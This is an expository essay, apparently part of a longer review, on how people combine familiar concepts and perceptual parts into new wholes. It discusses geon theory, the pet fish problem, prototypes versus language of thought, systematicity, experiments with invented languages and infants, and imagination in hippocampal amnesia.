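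Lupyan (2023) replies in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?* that people are much worse at logic than this theory suggests. Children under about five struggle to learn categories with even the simplest rules. Adults do better, but how well they learn a simple rule depends heavily on whether the features are easy to name. The study of invented concepts used adults and shapes with familiar names, so its participants may have been reasoning in English. Lupyan adds that "and" and "or" may themselves be learned, partly through language. He also notes that people's grasp of "odd" and "even" is fuzzy. This counts against the idea that graded judgements come from not knowing the rule, because most adults know what an even number is.

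In their response, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues blame errors in reasoning on how the mind forms and stores beliefs, not on the code it stores them in. They also say that the operators of a language of thought need not work like those of formal logic or English. Both points are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to test. If successful reasoning is evidence for built-in logic and errors are due to another cause, independent evidence about that cause is very important.

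Their better answer to the suggestion that people rely on words comes from geometry. In one experiment, participants had to find the odd shape out among several. They included French adults, French kindergartners and Himba adults, who had no formal schooling and no words for geometric shapes. A model that described each shape by a list of geometric properties matched the participants' performance better than the neural networks did. This suggests that people can use abstract properties without having names for them. But the finding isn't evidence about "and" or "not", and language may still influence how people use those concepts.

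"And" could be learned without being perceptual. Zhao and colleagues cite Piantadosi's argument that all such operations can be built from a few simpler ones that only arrange and apply symbols. A child who built "and" this way would have learned it, contrary to Fodor, but from operations even further removed from perception. To defend the claim that concepts originate in experience, an empiricist would have to show how experience supplies the operations as well as the features they combine.

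Chalmers, in *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, accepts Fodor's claim that thoughts have structure but rejects his claim that thinking consists of computing with symbols. The experiments on concept learning at least partly support this position. They give good reason to think that people's concepts have parts, including parts that nobody has seen, but they don't establish what kind of process combines those parts, because a neural network can predict the same choices.

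## When a whole has properties its parts lack

A black square only has to be black and square, but most combinations have properties that none of their parts has alone. A golden mountain, for example, would probably have a fence and armed guards, though mountains and gold rings usually have neither. Psychologists call these properties emergent features. They are a problem for any version of the recombination view that says we can work out the whole from the parts and their arrangement, and the problem arises in perception as well as in thought.

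### Objects as arrangements of simple volumes

In *Recognition-by-Components*, Biederman (1987) proposed that people recognise objects by dividing them into simple volumes called geons, such as blocks, cylinders, cones and wedges. In his account, the visual system divides an object where its outline turns sharply inwards, such as where a handle joins a cup, and matches each piece to the closest geon.

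Each geon is the volume that a flat shape sweeps out as it moves along a line. A circle moving along a straight line produces a cylinder, or a cone if the circle grows as it moves. The shape's edges can be straight or curved, and so can the line it moves along. The shape can have one of three degrees of symmetry, and its size can stay constant, grow, or grow and then shrink. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 geons. People can tell them apart from almost any angle because the differences remain visible in a flat image. For example, the sides of a cylinder look parallel, while those of a cone converge.

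The arrangement matters as much as the geons. A curved handle on the side of a cylinder makes a cup, and the same handle across the top makes a pail. Biederman counted about 58 ways to join two geons, depending on their relative size, which one is on top and where they touch. This gives about 75,000 possible objects with two geons and 154 million with three. He generously estimated that a person can recognise 30,000 objects, so two or three geons should usually be enough to identify an object.

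Biederman's group tested this by showing 48 people line drawings of common objects for a tenth of a second. An airplane that needed nine geons to look complete might appear with only its body and two wings. People correctly named almost 90% of such complex objects from just three or four geons. In other experiments, people named line drawings about as quickly as colour photographs, even for objects with a typical colour, such as bananas.

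Drawings with missing lines provide stronger evidence. The experiment used two damaged versions of drawings of 35 objects. One version lacked the middles of lines and curves, which a viewer can restore by continuing the line across the gap. The other lacked the lines where two parts met, so that continuing the remaining lines merged the parts. The handle of a cup, for instance, seemed to continue into the back of its rim. Given enough time, people named most of the drawings in the first version. In the second, the median error rate was 100%, and five seconds of viewing didn't help with most of the drawings. Even people who had already seen the intact drawings got more than 60% wrong.

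The second version had also lost many of its corners, which might have explained the result. To test this, the researchers deleted either the corners or the middles of lines from 18 drawings, without creating misleading continuations. When 65% of the outline was missing and people saw the drawing for a tenth of a second, the error rate was 54% without the corners and 31% without the middles. When they saw it for three-quarters of a second, both rates were below 10%. Corners help, but most of the damage in the first experiment came from lines that suggested the wrong parts.

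This is good evidence that people need to find an object's parts to recognise it, but it doesn't show that the parts are Biederman's 36 geons. He acknowledged that no experiment had tested that set, or even whether the set was limited. Biederman (2001) describes a continuing dispute with theorists who think people match what they see to stored views of whole objects. The results with deleted lines are hard to explain with the simplest theory of that kind, because both versions kept about the same amount of the original outline and so should have overlapped about equally well with a stored view.

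### Triangles, arrows and faces

In 1977, James Pomerantz and colleagues showed people four diagonal lines, one of which sloped the other way, and asked them to find the odd one out. They then added an identical L-shaped corner to all four lines. Although the corners gave no information about which line was different, people found the odd one more than twice as fast, because the corner makes a triangle with one slope and an arrow with the other. Psychologists call this effect configural superiority.

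The experiment measures how quickly people can tell figures apart, and it shows that they can respond to a triangle without first working out which way each of its lines slopes. This is a problem for a theory in which vision identifies single lines and then assembles them, but not for Biederman's. In his theory, people identify a geon from features that already involve several lines, such as parallel edges, or three edges that meet in the shape of an arrow or a Y. Perhaps the right primitives are geons rather than single lines.

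Faces are harder to fit into a theory of parts. Andrew Young and colleagues (1987) joined the top half of one famous face to the bottom half of another. When the halves lined up, they looked like a new person, and people had more trouble naming the top half than when the halves were shifted apart. This difference, called the composite face effect, measures how much one half interferes with recognising the other. It disappeared when the pictures were turned upside down, although the halves and their arrangement stayed the same, so the interference must also depend on how people perceive upright faces.

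If people recognised a face from a list of parts, they should have been able to name the top half and ignore the bottom half, much as they named an airplane without most of its parts. Biederman had already suggested that faces might be an exception to his theory. Thousands of faces share the same parts in the same arrangement, and we tell them apart by small differences in measurement, which geons don't capture. He thought people might have evolved special mechanisms for this. He also expected people to recognise things without definite boundaries, such as sand and water, mainly by colour and texture. His theory therefore explains the recognition of objects like cups and airplanes better than it explains vision in general.

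### The pet fish problem

Prototype theories, which treat a concept as a set of typical properties, need a way to determine what makes a good example of a combined concept. Hampton, Dillane and colleagues (2010), in *Conjunctions of Social Categories Considered from Different Points of View*, trace the debate to Lotfi Zadeh, who in 1965 proposed sets to which things belong by degrees, from 0 to 1. Zadeh suggested calculating how well something fits "A and B" by taking the lower of its scores for A and B, or by multiplying the two.

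In 1981, Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith argued that these rules fail for combinations such as "pet fish". Their example was the guppy, but a goldfish shows the same problem. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a goldfish scores 0.7 as a pet, because people think of dogs first, and 0.6 as a fish, because they think of salmon. Taking the lower score gives 0.6 for "pet fish", and multiplying the scores gives 0.42. But a goldfish is an almost perfect pet fish and should score perhaps 0.95. Neither rule can give a combination a higher score than its parts. Smith and Osherson later confirmed that people rate a brown apple as a better example of "brown apple" than of "apple".

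A more complicated formula won't solve the problem. Suppose a goldfish scored 0.5 as a pet, 0.5 as a fish and 0.95 as a pet fish. Some odd fruit might score 0.5 as an apple and 0.5 as something that is not an apple, but it should presumably score 0 as "an apple that is not an apple". The two starting scores are the same in both cases but the right answers differ, so no formula that uses only those scores can give both answers. Osherson and Smith published a general proof that no formula of this kind works for every pair of concepts.

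A defender of Zadeh's rules can reply that these scores measure how typical something is, not whether it belongs to the category. A goldfish is definitely both a pet and a fish, so its membership score for each is 1. The lower of the two is also 1, which is the correct score for "pet fish". But people's judgements about membership break the rules too. *Emergent Attributes in Combined Concepts* (Hampton, 1996) gives the example of chess. People may say that chess is not a sport and later agree that it is a "sport which is a game". Psychologists call this overextension. Hampton's explanation is that people judge by similarity, and chess is similar enough to their idea of a sport that is a game.

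### Combining properties instead of scores

Later theories combine the typical properties themselves. *On prototypes as defaults* (Jönsson and Hampton, 2007) describes two such theories. In the first, by Smith, Osherson and two colleagues, the word "brown" sets the apple's colour to brown and makes colour more important. A brown apple therefore matches "brown apple" better than "apple". This works for simple cases, but some words change more than one property. *The modifier effect in within-category induction* (Jönsson and Hampton, 2011) gives the example of a glass apple, which also lacks the usual skin and taste.

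The second theory is Hampton's own. It builds a prototype for the combination in six steps:

1. List the properties of both concepts.
2. Keep every property that is necessary for either one.
3. Average the weights of the others, counting a missing property as 0.
4. Drop properties with a low average.
5. Use general knowledge to check for conflicts, and remove or add properties to resolve them.
6. Add properties of any remembered examples.

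The table applies these steps to "pet fish", again with made-up weights.

| Property | Pet | Fish | Average | Result for "pet fish" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has gills | 0 | Necessary | – | Kept as necessary |
| Lives in someone's home | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | Kept |
| Is caught for food | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 | Dropped for its low weight |
| Is cuddly | 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 | Removed because fish are cold and slippery |
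| Lives in a bowl | 0 | 0 | 0 | Added from memories of goldfish |

A goldfish fits the finished list better than it fits the list for "pet" or "fish", so the model gives the right answer. The first four steps are composition in the strict sense because they use only the two concepts and a rule, while the last two can draw on anything the person knows.

### Where emergent features come from

The last two steps make little difference to everyday categories. Hampton had people list properties of categories such as pets, birds and "pets which are also birds", and had others rate how important each property was. Only 3 of 174 properties were unimportant for both parts but important for the combination regardless of which part was named first. One was that pet birds live in cages. People probably know this from seeing pet birds, in which case they only have to think of a parakeet and describe it.

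Hampton tried to exclude such memories by using combinations like "vehicles which are not machines". The typical estimate was that 0% of vehicles are natural but 35% of vehicles that are not machines are. These estimates are inconsistent, because vehicles that are not machines are still vehicles. People may have thought of horses, which they hadn't counted as vehicles before. The combination seems to have changed what one of its parts meant, although clear cases like this were rare.

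Unlikely combinations of social categories produce more emergent features. In 1990, Ziva Kunda, Dale Miller and Theresa Claire asked people to describe a Harvard-educated carpenter. According to Hampton, participants might suggest that the person had dropped out, had become disillusioned with the business world or wanted to make very fine furniture. These features explain how someone with a Harvard education became a carpenter.

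Reid Hastie and colleagues measured the same tendency with rating scales, such as "warm" to "cold". They counted a rating as emergent if it fell outside the range of the ratings for the two parts. This happened for 33% of ratings of mismatched pairs, such as a feminist bank teller, and 23% of ratings of matched pairs, such as a feminist social worker. People don't use such scales with perfect consistency, so some of the emergent ratings are probably noise. The difference between the two figures is better evidence that people add features when the parts seem to conflict. When participants thought aloud, some remembered a similar person, some applied a general rule about life, and others imagined how the person would cope.

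Hampton and Dillane's group also found that people weigh the parts differently depending on their point of view. Participants rated descriptions of people such as a socialist stockbroker while imagining that they belonged to one of the two groups. They mostly gave the combined person the properties of the other group. Those who imagined being socialists, for example, saw a socialist stockbroker as much like any other stockbroker. Across four pairs, the combination kept 69% of the properties participants attributed to the other group, but only 17% of those they attributed to their own. Simple averaging would not produce such a difference. Another 22 properties, including "traitor", applied to the combination but to neither group alone.

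Opinions about the parts also predicted opinions about the whole poorly. Hampton and colleagues report that participants who imagined being Conservatives disagreed with those who imagined being trade unionists about both groups, but the two sets of participants largely agreed about a Conservative who is a trade unionist (a correlation of 0.68).

When people imagine a combination that can hardly exist, they have to invent some of its properties. Hampton asked 20 people to imagine objects such as a piece of furniture that is also a fruit. Everyone faced the same problem, that fruit rots and furniture should last, but the two concepts did not determine how they solved it. Some people imagined a fruit that took a very long time to decay, some accepted that they would have to replace the furniture regularly, and others kept the fruit growing on its vine in a large pot in the living room. By Hampton's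 rough count, the descriptions contained about 220 properties that came mainly from one of the two concepts and 170 that were new to the combination.

### Whether prototypes are concepts

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore drew a stronger conclusion in *The red herring and the pet fish* (1996). They argued that concepts must compose, because people can think an unlimited number of thoughts, and that prototypes don't compose, so concepts are not prototypes. Fodor accepted that people associate prototypes with their concepts. But in his view, the concept of a pet fish consists only of the concepts of a pet and a fish, suitably joined, and means only that something is both. He thought the belief that pet fish live in bowls comes from general knowledge that we consult afterwards.

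Jönsson and Hampton object that this only moves the problem to a later stage, because someone still has to explain which properties people expect a pet fish to have. That is fair, but the move does explain how we can understand a phrase like "Peruvian pet fish" without knowing what a typical one looks like. Shea's distinction between a concept and the information it gives access to allows for both stages. Concepts combine freely as labels. When someone imagines the scene, the information attached to each label adjusts to fit the others, so "green leaf" brings to mind a different green from "green sea". The rule for joining labels can stay simple even though the result depends on what the person knows. Shea only sketches how the adjustment works.

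Another reply to Fodor and Lepore is that prototypes compose by default. People might assume that a new combination keeps the noun's typical properties unless they have a reason to think otherwise. Connolly, Fodor and colleagues tested this in *Why stereotypes don't even make good defaults* (2007) by asking 40 people to rate, from 1 to 10, how likely sentences were to be true. Jönsson and Hampton later repeated the experiment with 29 students in London. The table shows the average ratings, with one of the 40 sets of sentences as an example.

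| Example | Original experiment | Repetition in London |
|---|---|---|
| Ducks have webbed feet | 8.36 | 8.31 |
| Quacking ducks have webbed feet | 7.71 | 7.51 |
| Baby ducks have webbed feet | 6.91 | 6.59 |
| Baby Peruvian ducks have webbed feet | 6.48 | 6.27 |

The ratings fell as the descriptions became more specific, even though nothing about being young or Peruvian suggests that a duck lacks webbed feet. Connolly and colleagues concluded that people don't assume by default that a more specific kind of thing has the properties typical of the general kind. They also argued that this assumption would be a bad strategy, since an unusual kind of thing may well be an exception.

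The ratings suggest a weaker conclusion, because even the lowest averages are above the middle of the scale. *Default Inheritance in Modified Statements* (Strößner, 2021) reanalysed the original data and found that sentences with high ratings tended to keep them when an unusual description was added to the noun (a correlation of 0.60). People still seem to have relied on what they believed about ducks, but with less confidence.

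In another experiment, Jönsson and Hampton showed people both sentences together and asked which was more likely to be true. People judged them equally likely in 60% of cases with two unusual descriptions, 61% with one and 69% with a typical description like "quacking". Most of those who preferred the shorter sentence said the longer one was an odd thing to say, or gave a specific reason, for example that unripe peaches are less juicy. Jönsson and Hampton estimate that fewer than one comparison in ten showed doubt without such an explanation. This method may underestimate the doubt, because seeing the sentences together makes it obvious that baby ducks are ducks.

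Some of the doubt is clearly a mistake. People also rated "All strawberries have seeds" as more likely than "All Lithuanian strawberries have seeds", although the first can't be true unless the second is. Strößner describes experiments by Christina Gagné and Thomas Spalding in which ratings fell even when the added word was meaningless, so people can't have been relying on facts about what it described.

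None of this settles whether concepts are prototypes. Beliefs about webbed feet should carry over from ducks to baby ducks if the prototype of a duck becomes part of the prototype of a baby duck, but also if people first understand "baby duck" in Fodor's minimal way and then reason that ducks usually have webbed feet. Strößner looked for automatic carry-over in cases where background knowledge suggested otherwise and found no good evidence of it, which favours the reasoning explanation. Hampton et al. (2011) concluded from six experiments that the falling ratings mainly reflect a lack of confidence in general statements about unfamiliar things, and that they support neither theory.

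### Joining first and repairing afterwards

The recombination view is consistent with these findings if people first join the parts and then use memory and general knowledge to add features, remove others and resolve conflicts. This version is compatible with Fodor's theory, in which the first stage joins bare concepts, and with Hampton's, in which it merges lists of properties. The findings rule out a version in which the two concepts and the rule for joining them are enough to predict what people will expect of the whole.

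The association Hume described between related ideas explains part of the second stage. Gold could make us think of thieves, and thieves of guards, which would explain why a golden mountain brings guards to mind. But association doesn't explain why people stop thinking of a pet as cuddly when it is a fish. To do that, they have to notice that two properties conflict and decide which one to give up.

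The repairs mostly consist of familiar material. People knew about disillusionment with business before they heard of a Harvard-educated carpenter, and about plant pots before they imagined a chair that was also a fruit. These features are new to the combination but not to the person. They are good evidence that people draw on many more parts than the phrase mentions, but not that thought goes beyond familiar parts.

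## Whether people combine known parts systematically

People can imagine a chair that is also a fruit, but that doesn't tell us how freely concepts combine. A mind might form some combinations and be unable to form others from the same parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), argue that human minds have no such gaps, and that this is strong evidence for a language of thought. Their opponents were connectionists, who model the mind as a neural network. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

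1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. Structured symbols explain this, because both thoughts then consist of the same parts joined by the same rule.
3. Association between units doesn't guarantee it.
4. So the mind is a symbol system, even if it runs on a network of neurons.

Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate an unsystematic mind by describing someone who learns a language from an enormous phrase book. This learner might be able to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not know how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never like this, and Fodor and Pylyshyn think it likely that most animals aren't either. They would find it odd if we could teach an animal to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle, but could never teach it to choose the one in which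 the triangle is larger.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also argue from the productivity of thought, its apparently unlimited range. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland had objected that people can hardly follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that everyone understands the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built, which also nests one clause inside another, so nesting alone doesn't explain the difficulty. People also do better with more time or a pencil and paper, which suggests that limited memory restricts their use of a more general ability. But Fodor and Pylyshyn prefer to rest their case on systematicity, which is less disputed.

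A rule that allows any noun phrase on either side of "loves" illustrates the second premise. With "John" and "the girl", it produces four sentences, and a speaker who knows the rule can form all of them. But symbols don't guarantee this by themselves. A programmer could write a grammar with separate lists of names for lovers and the loved, and put "John" only on the first. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence that children never go through a stage where they build noun phrases differently before and after the verb. This supports the claim that people are systematic, but it doesn't explain why they learn such general rules.

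The third premise is easiest to see in a network with one unit for each thought. A designer can include a unit for "John loves the girl" without including one for "the girl loves John". Units for roles, such as "John as lover" and "Mary as loved", are no better. The thought that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally would activate the same units as the thought that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary, which is the binding problem again. More specific units would separate the two thoughts, but the network would need about as many units as there are sentences. A designer could include both members of every pair, but Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that this wouldn't explain why nature produces only systematic minds.

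They accept that a network can run a symbol system, the way computer hardware runs a program. *Systematicity redux* argues that connectionists must either leave systematicity unexplained or explain it by building a language of thought out of units.

Fodor and Pylyshyn say in a footnote that Hume "cheated" by adding an imagination that takes ideas apart and recombines them. Association only makes one idea more likely to follow another, so it can't build a unicorn from a horse and a horn. In their view, adding this imagination let Hume explain new thoughts, for which connectionists had no explanation, but someone who explains the mind by association can't consistently assume it.

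### How general thought has to be

Gareth Evans's generality constraint (1982) likewise requires that anyone who has a concept can combine it freely with their other concepts. Evans added two qualifications, as Clapp and Duhau note in *Varieties of the Generality Constraint* (2011). He excluded combinations of mismatched categories, so someone who can think that two is prime needn't be able to think that Caesar is prime. He also conceded that the constraint might be an ideal that our thoughts only approximate.

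Clapp and Duhau add that the constraint is vague about what counts as being able to think something and how many combinations a person must manage. Even normal adults probably don't satisfy it if we interpret it strictly in every respect, and a version that is loose in every respect is plausible but isn't very informative.

Shea defends a broad version, on which subject matter doesn't restrict what we can combine. The brain's map of space represents where places are but can't be used to compare their rents, and vision can attach a colour to a moving object but probably not a personality. In thought, we can combine all of these, though we may not be able to imagine the result. Most people seem to understand "Caesar is prime" well enough to reject it, which favours Shea's version over Evans's.

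Evans also suggested how to test whether someone combines parts. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes his example of a language with 10 names and 10 predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker might know the 20 words and how to join them, while another has learned the 100 sentences separately. Both understand all 100 sentences, so to tell the speakers apart, we can introduce a new name in one sentence and see whether each speaker understands it with the other nine predicates.

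### Reasoning that depends on content

O'Reilly, Petrov and colleagues argue in *How Limited Systematicity Emerges* that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claim. People can easily decide whose ID to check in a bar where drinkers must be over 21, but do much worse when the same logical problem is put in abstract terms. Even trained scientists reason differently about simple "if" statements depending on what the statements are about. The content shouldn't make this difference if people applied rules only to the form of a thought.

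The usual reply is that people have the general ability but don't always manage to use it, for example because their memory is limited. O'Reilly and colleagues answer that commercial symbol-processing programs have few such limits, yet have famously struggled with the common sense that people use effortlessly. That is a good reason to doubt that intelligence is only symbol processing, but it doesn't show that people can't combine concepts freely. Someone who fails the abstract problem can still understand its rule, and would understand it with the terms swapped. People's failures are stronger evidence against another of Fodor and Pylyshyn's claims, that people who can draw one inference can draw others of the same logical form.

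O'Reilly and colleagues accept that people are systematic to some extent. We can learn logic and algebra, and we can see the flaw in arguing that a feather can't be dark because it is light and what is light can't be dark. If people can learn to keep the meaning of "light" fixed in an argument, perhaps they also learn to combine parts systematically in general. Russin and colleagues argue that some neural networks do learn to do this. If so, Fodor and Pylyshyn could be right that a network's design doesn't guarantee systematicity but wrong that only a symbol system can explain it.

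### Commands in an invented language

Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019), in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, note that arguments about how people generalise had mostly relied on thought experiments. They therefore taught people a small invented language in which each instruction stands for a row of coloured circles. The words and colours varied between participants. This is one version:

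| Word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| dax, wif, lug | Red, green, blue | |
| fep | Repeat the colour before it three times | dax fep = red red red |
| blicket | Put the second colour between two copies of the first | wif blicket dax = green red green |
| kiki | Work out both sides, then swap them | dax kiki lug = blue red |

In the instruction "wif blicket dax kiki lug", kiki swaps the outputs of the parts on either side of it. The examples that people studied showed that kiki applies last, so they should first work out those two parts. "Wif blicket dax" gives green red green and "lug" gives blue, so the swap gives blue green red green. Someone who applied kiki first would instead get green blue red green, so people need to know the order in which to apply the words as well as what each one means.

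Thirty people took part online. They saw only two examples of each function before being tested on it, and the examples stayed on the screen. After exclusions, they got 84.3% of the answers right when an instruction used one function and 76.0% when it combined several. An answer counted as right only if every circle was correct. People got 72.5% right on instructions with six words, three functions and six circles, although the most complicated example had only five words and four circles. One instruction with this structure is "lug blicket wif kiki dax fep", which gives red red red blue green blue.

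This is good evidence that people used rules. The test was similar to the one Evans proposed, because every test instruction contained a colour word that people had seen only on its own. In nearly all tests, copying an example and replacing one colour word would have given the wrong answer. Ordinary neural networks trained on the same 14 examples got at most 2.5% right, though *Compositional-ARC* (2025) describes a later network that Lake and Baroni trained for such tasks by meta-learning.

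People still got about a quarter of the combined instructions wrong, even though they could see the examples. The figures exclude people who failed attention checks or couldn't reproduce the examples. With everyone included, overall accuracy was 72.0%.

Many of the mistakes followed a pattern. In 24.4% of all errors, people translated each word into one circle, so that "dax fep" might become red followed by some other colour. In 23.3% of errors on instructions with kiki, they joined the two sides without swapping them, so that "dax kiki lug" became red blue. A person who makes the second mistake is still using a rule to combine parts, although the rule is wrong.

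Two further experiments suggest that people already held these assumptions before the task. In one, 22 people learned that "dax" meant red, then guessed what "zup" meant with only red and blue available. Eighteen answered with a single blue circle, as if a new word had to mean something new. People relied on this assumption less when they had more colours to choose from or when other examples contradicted it. In the other experiment, 29 people saw no examples and guessed the meanings of instructions such as "fep", "fep fep" and "fep wif". Seventeen gave each word its own colour and kept the colours in the order of the words.

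Lake and colleagues argue that such assumptions help people learn, because someone who treated each instruction as an indivisible whole could never generalise. But the participants were adults who already spoke a language, in which words mostly have separate meanings. The experiments can't show whether they would have split up the instructions without that experience.

### Learning one feature at a time

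*Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization* (Dekker, Otto and Summerfield, 2022) used a task less like a language. People saw a coloured shape, such as a red crab, and dragged a pirate to where they thought it belonged on the screen. In one version, the places formed a grid in which, for example, colour determined the column and shape the row. In another, one feature determined the distance from the centre of a circle and the other the direction. Nobody told the participants these rules.

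Five colours and five shapes make 25 combinations. In each of 14 rounds, people practised nine of them with feedback and then placed the other 16 without feedback. One group practised every shape in one colour and every colour in one shape, so that only one feature changed at a time. The other group practised combinations from the diagonals of the grid, or the equivalent in the circle, so that both features changed together. Both groups saw every colour and every shape during practice.

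A second experiment changed only the order of practice. Everyone practised one row and one column, or one ring and one spoke of the circle, either one after the other or mixed together. The table shows the share of people and networks that generalised, meaning in the later rounds their answers on the 16 new combinations fitted the correct places better than random placement would.

| Layout | Practice | People | Standard network | Modified network |
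|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | One feature changes | 75% | 0% | 83% |
| Grid | Both change | 34% | 39% | 52% |
| Circle | One feature changes | 84% | 0% | 90% |
| Circle | Both change | 70% | 0% | 14% |
| Grid | Row and column separately | 81% | 2% | 81% |
| Grid | Row and column mixed | 60% | 0% | 75% |
| Circle | Ring and spoke separately | 92% | 21% | 84% |
| Circle | Ring and spoke mixed | 80% | 23% | 72% |

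People generalised more often when they could study one feature at a time. For the circle, the differences in these percentages are small enough that they alone could be due to chance, but people's average scores on the new combinations also differed reliably. Overall, 72% of people and 11% of standard networks generalised, although the networks did slightly better by this measure on the grid when both features changed.

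The modified network had extra connections that acted as gates. A gate opened when a feature and a direction of movement tended to change together from one trial to the next. If only the colour changes and the correct place moves only sideways, the network links colour, but not shape, to sideways movement. When both features change at once, it can't easily isolate the one that matters. The network reproduced most of the effects of practice, but it did far worse than people on the circle when both features changed. Dekker and colleagues suggest that people may use other kinds of memory there. They also acknowledge that people might learn from what stays the same rather than from what changes, since this task can't distinguish the two.

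The gated network is a counterexample to a strong reading of Fodor and Pylyshyn's third premise, because a fairly simple mechanism made networks generalise without sentence-like symbols. But the task never requires participants to use the same part in two roles, as understanding both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" does. Colour always has one role and shape the other, so participants only need to pair familiar colours with familiar shapes and add up what each contributes.

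Even so, more than a quarter of the adults failed. That figure excludes 127 of the original 605 participants, who hadn't learned the practice combinations well enough. If we count them as failures too, only 57% succeeded. Other kinds of generalisation are harder still. Dekker and colleagues cite a 1901 study in which long practice at judging the areas of rectangles didn't help people judge the areas of other shapes.

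### Children and infants

If systematicity comes from how the mind is built, we would expect it early in life. In *Compositional Reasoning in Early Childhood*, Piantadosi and Aslin (2016) tested 21 children aged about three and a half to four and a half. The children watched a car with red or blue dots or stars drive behind a screen that could change the car's colour or pattern. After learning what each screen did, they saw the car pass behind two screens in a row and chose its final appearance from four pictures, without being told whether they were right.

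The children chose correctly about half the time with one screen, and only slightly less often with two. Guessing would give 25%. When one screen changed the colour and the other the pattern, they were right on 50% to 55% of trials. A child who applied only one change would have got all of these trials wrong, so many children must have applied both.

When both screens changed the same feature, for instance from red to blue and back to red, the children did no better than chance. Forgetting the order of the screens doesn't fully explain this, because a child who still knew the pattern would be right half the time, which is better than chance. The failure matters because the order of the screens affects the result only in these trials. In the other trials, a red car with dots that passes a blue screen and a star screen ends up blue with stars whichever screen comes first. Success in those trials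 therefore shows that children combine two changes, but not that they apply one change to the result of the other. Piantadosi and Aslin accept that the children may have treated each screen as a clue to the final appearance.

Even infants can combine concepts in new ways. In *Early-emerging combinatorial thought*, Pomiechowska, Bródy and colleagues (2024) studied how infants combine kinds of object with quantities. A conference summary, *Infants combine kind and quantity concepts*, describes three eye-tracking experiments with 60 infants. Twelve-month-olds learned two made-up words, one for a single thing and one for a pair. They then saw pictures of one duck, two ducks, one ball and two balls, and heard one of the new words with a familiar word such as "ball". When the words meant "one ball", they looked towards the single ball. An infant who understood only "ball" would have had no reason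 to prefer the single ball to the pair.

In *Function composition in human infants*, Pomiechowska, Teglas and Kovacs tested 48 infants aged 15 months with a tool that had two handles. One handle changed an object into another kind of object, and the other duplicated it. The infants combined the two functions without being trained to combine them. This is closer to Piantadosi and Aslin's task and has the same limitation, which is that the order of the functions doesn't affect the result. Turning a duck into a ball and then duplicating it gives two balls, and so does duplicating the duck first. "One ball" likewise requires only that the picture match both words.

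These successes may also depend on prompting. *Dogs as a model to study the emergence of concept manipulation skills* reviews evidence that young infants have trouble using their concepts in such tasks, but can succeed when an experimenter helps them, for example by pointing at the object or showing a picture of it.

Research on number provides better evidence of rule use. *Origins of numbers* describes an experiment in which children aged four to six learned that "gobi" meant three, from phrases such as "one gobi house". They immediately took "two gobi" to mean six. Adding the two numbers would have given five, so they seem to have understood the phrase as two groups of three. The same review reports that five-month-olds can tell four groups of two from two groups of four. Both contain eight objects, so the infants must notice how the objects are arranged. But they might do this by grouping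 what they see, without a rule they could apply to new cases.

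## How the brain assembles new combinations

To learn how the brain combines familiar things, researchers have studied people with brain damage and recorded brain activity while people do the combining. A child's answer that "two gobi" means six doesn't show how the brain combined the words. Much of this research concerns the hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain that people need in order to remember events.

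### Imagining a beach with a damaged hippocampus

Hume thought that imagination, unlike memory, is free to rearrange things. If he was right, someone who lost their memory for events could still imagine new ones, such as a day at the beach, as long as they knew what sand and waves are like. Early cases gave reason to doubt this. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* describes the amnesic patient H.M., who had lost his hippocampus and nearby tissue to surgery. When asked in 1992 what he would do the next day, he replied "whatever is beneficial".

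*Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2007) compared five men who had amnesia and damage to both hippocampi with ten healthy men of similar age, education and IQ. Each man tried to imagine ten scenes, such as lying on a tropical beach, and describe them in as much detail as he could without using a real memory.

| Average score | Patients | Controls |
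|---|---|---|
| Overall richness (0–60) | 27.5 | 45.1 |
| Objects, people and animals | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Sensory descriptions | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Spatial references | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| Thoughts, feelings and actions | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Spatial coherence | 0.1 | 3.7 |

The patients mentioned about three-quarters as many objects, people and animals as the controls, but made fewer than half as many spatial references. The coherence score comes from statements the men chose to describe their own images, and the patients chose statements that suggested separate fragments more than a whole scene. Hassabis and colleagues propose that the hippocampus provides a spatial setting that holds the parts together. But the patients also mentioned half as many thoughts, feelings and actions as the controls, so their difficulty may not be purely spatial.

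A lack of material to combine doesn't seem to explain the result. The patients still had their general knowledge, and one of them did no better when the researchers gave him relevant photographs, sounds and smells. The patients also didn't repeat themselves, as they might have if they kept forgetting what they had just described. The main scorer knew which men were patients, which weakens the evidence, but a second scorer who didn't know gave similar scores to a small sample.

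One of the five patients, P01, imagined scenes as richly as the controls. Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010), in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, compare P01 with Jon, who has had amnesia since childhood and could also imagine scenes. Both men had lost half the volume of each hippocampus, but brain scans showed activity in the remaining tissue, which may have been enough for the task. *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* describes another case of amnesia from early in life. Results from such patients are mixed, and those who succeed may have learned to imagine in a different way while growing up.

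In 2010, the memory researcher Larry Squire and colleagues reported that patients with hippocampal damage could imagine future events. *Sparing of spatial mental imagery in patients with hippocampal lesions* found that such patients also kept their spatial imagery. Surviving hippocampal tissue could explain these successes too. Alternatively, the patients who failed may have had further damage that the scans missed. Hassabis and colleagues admit that nobody can be certain from a scan that damage is confined to one structure. Both explanations are hard to test because nobody can measure the condition of the relevant tissue well in a living patient.

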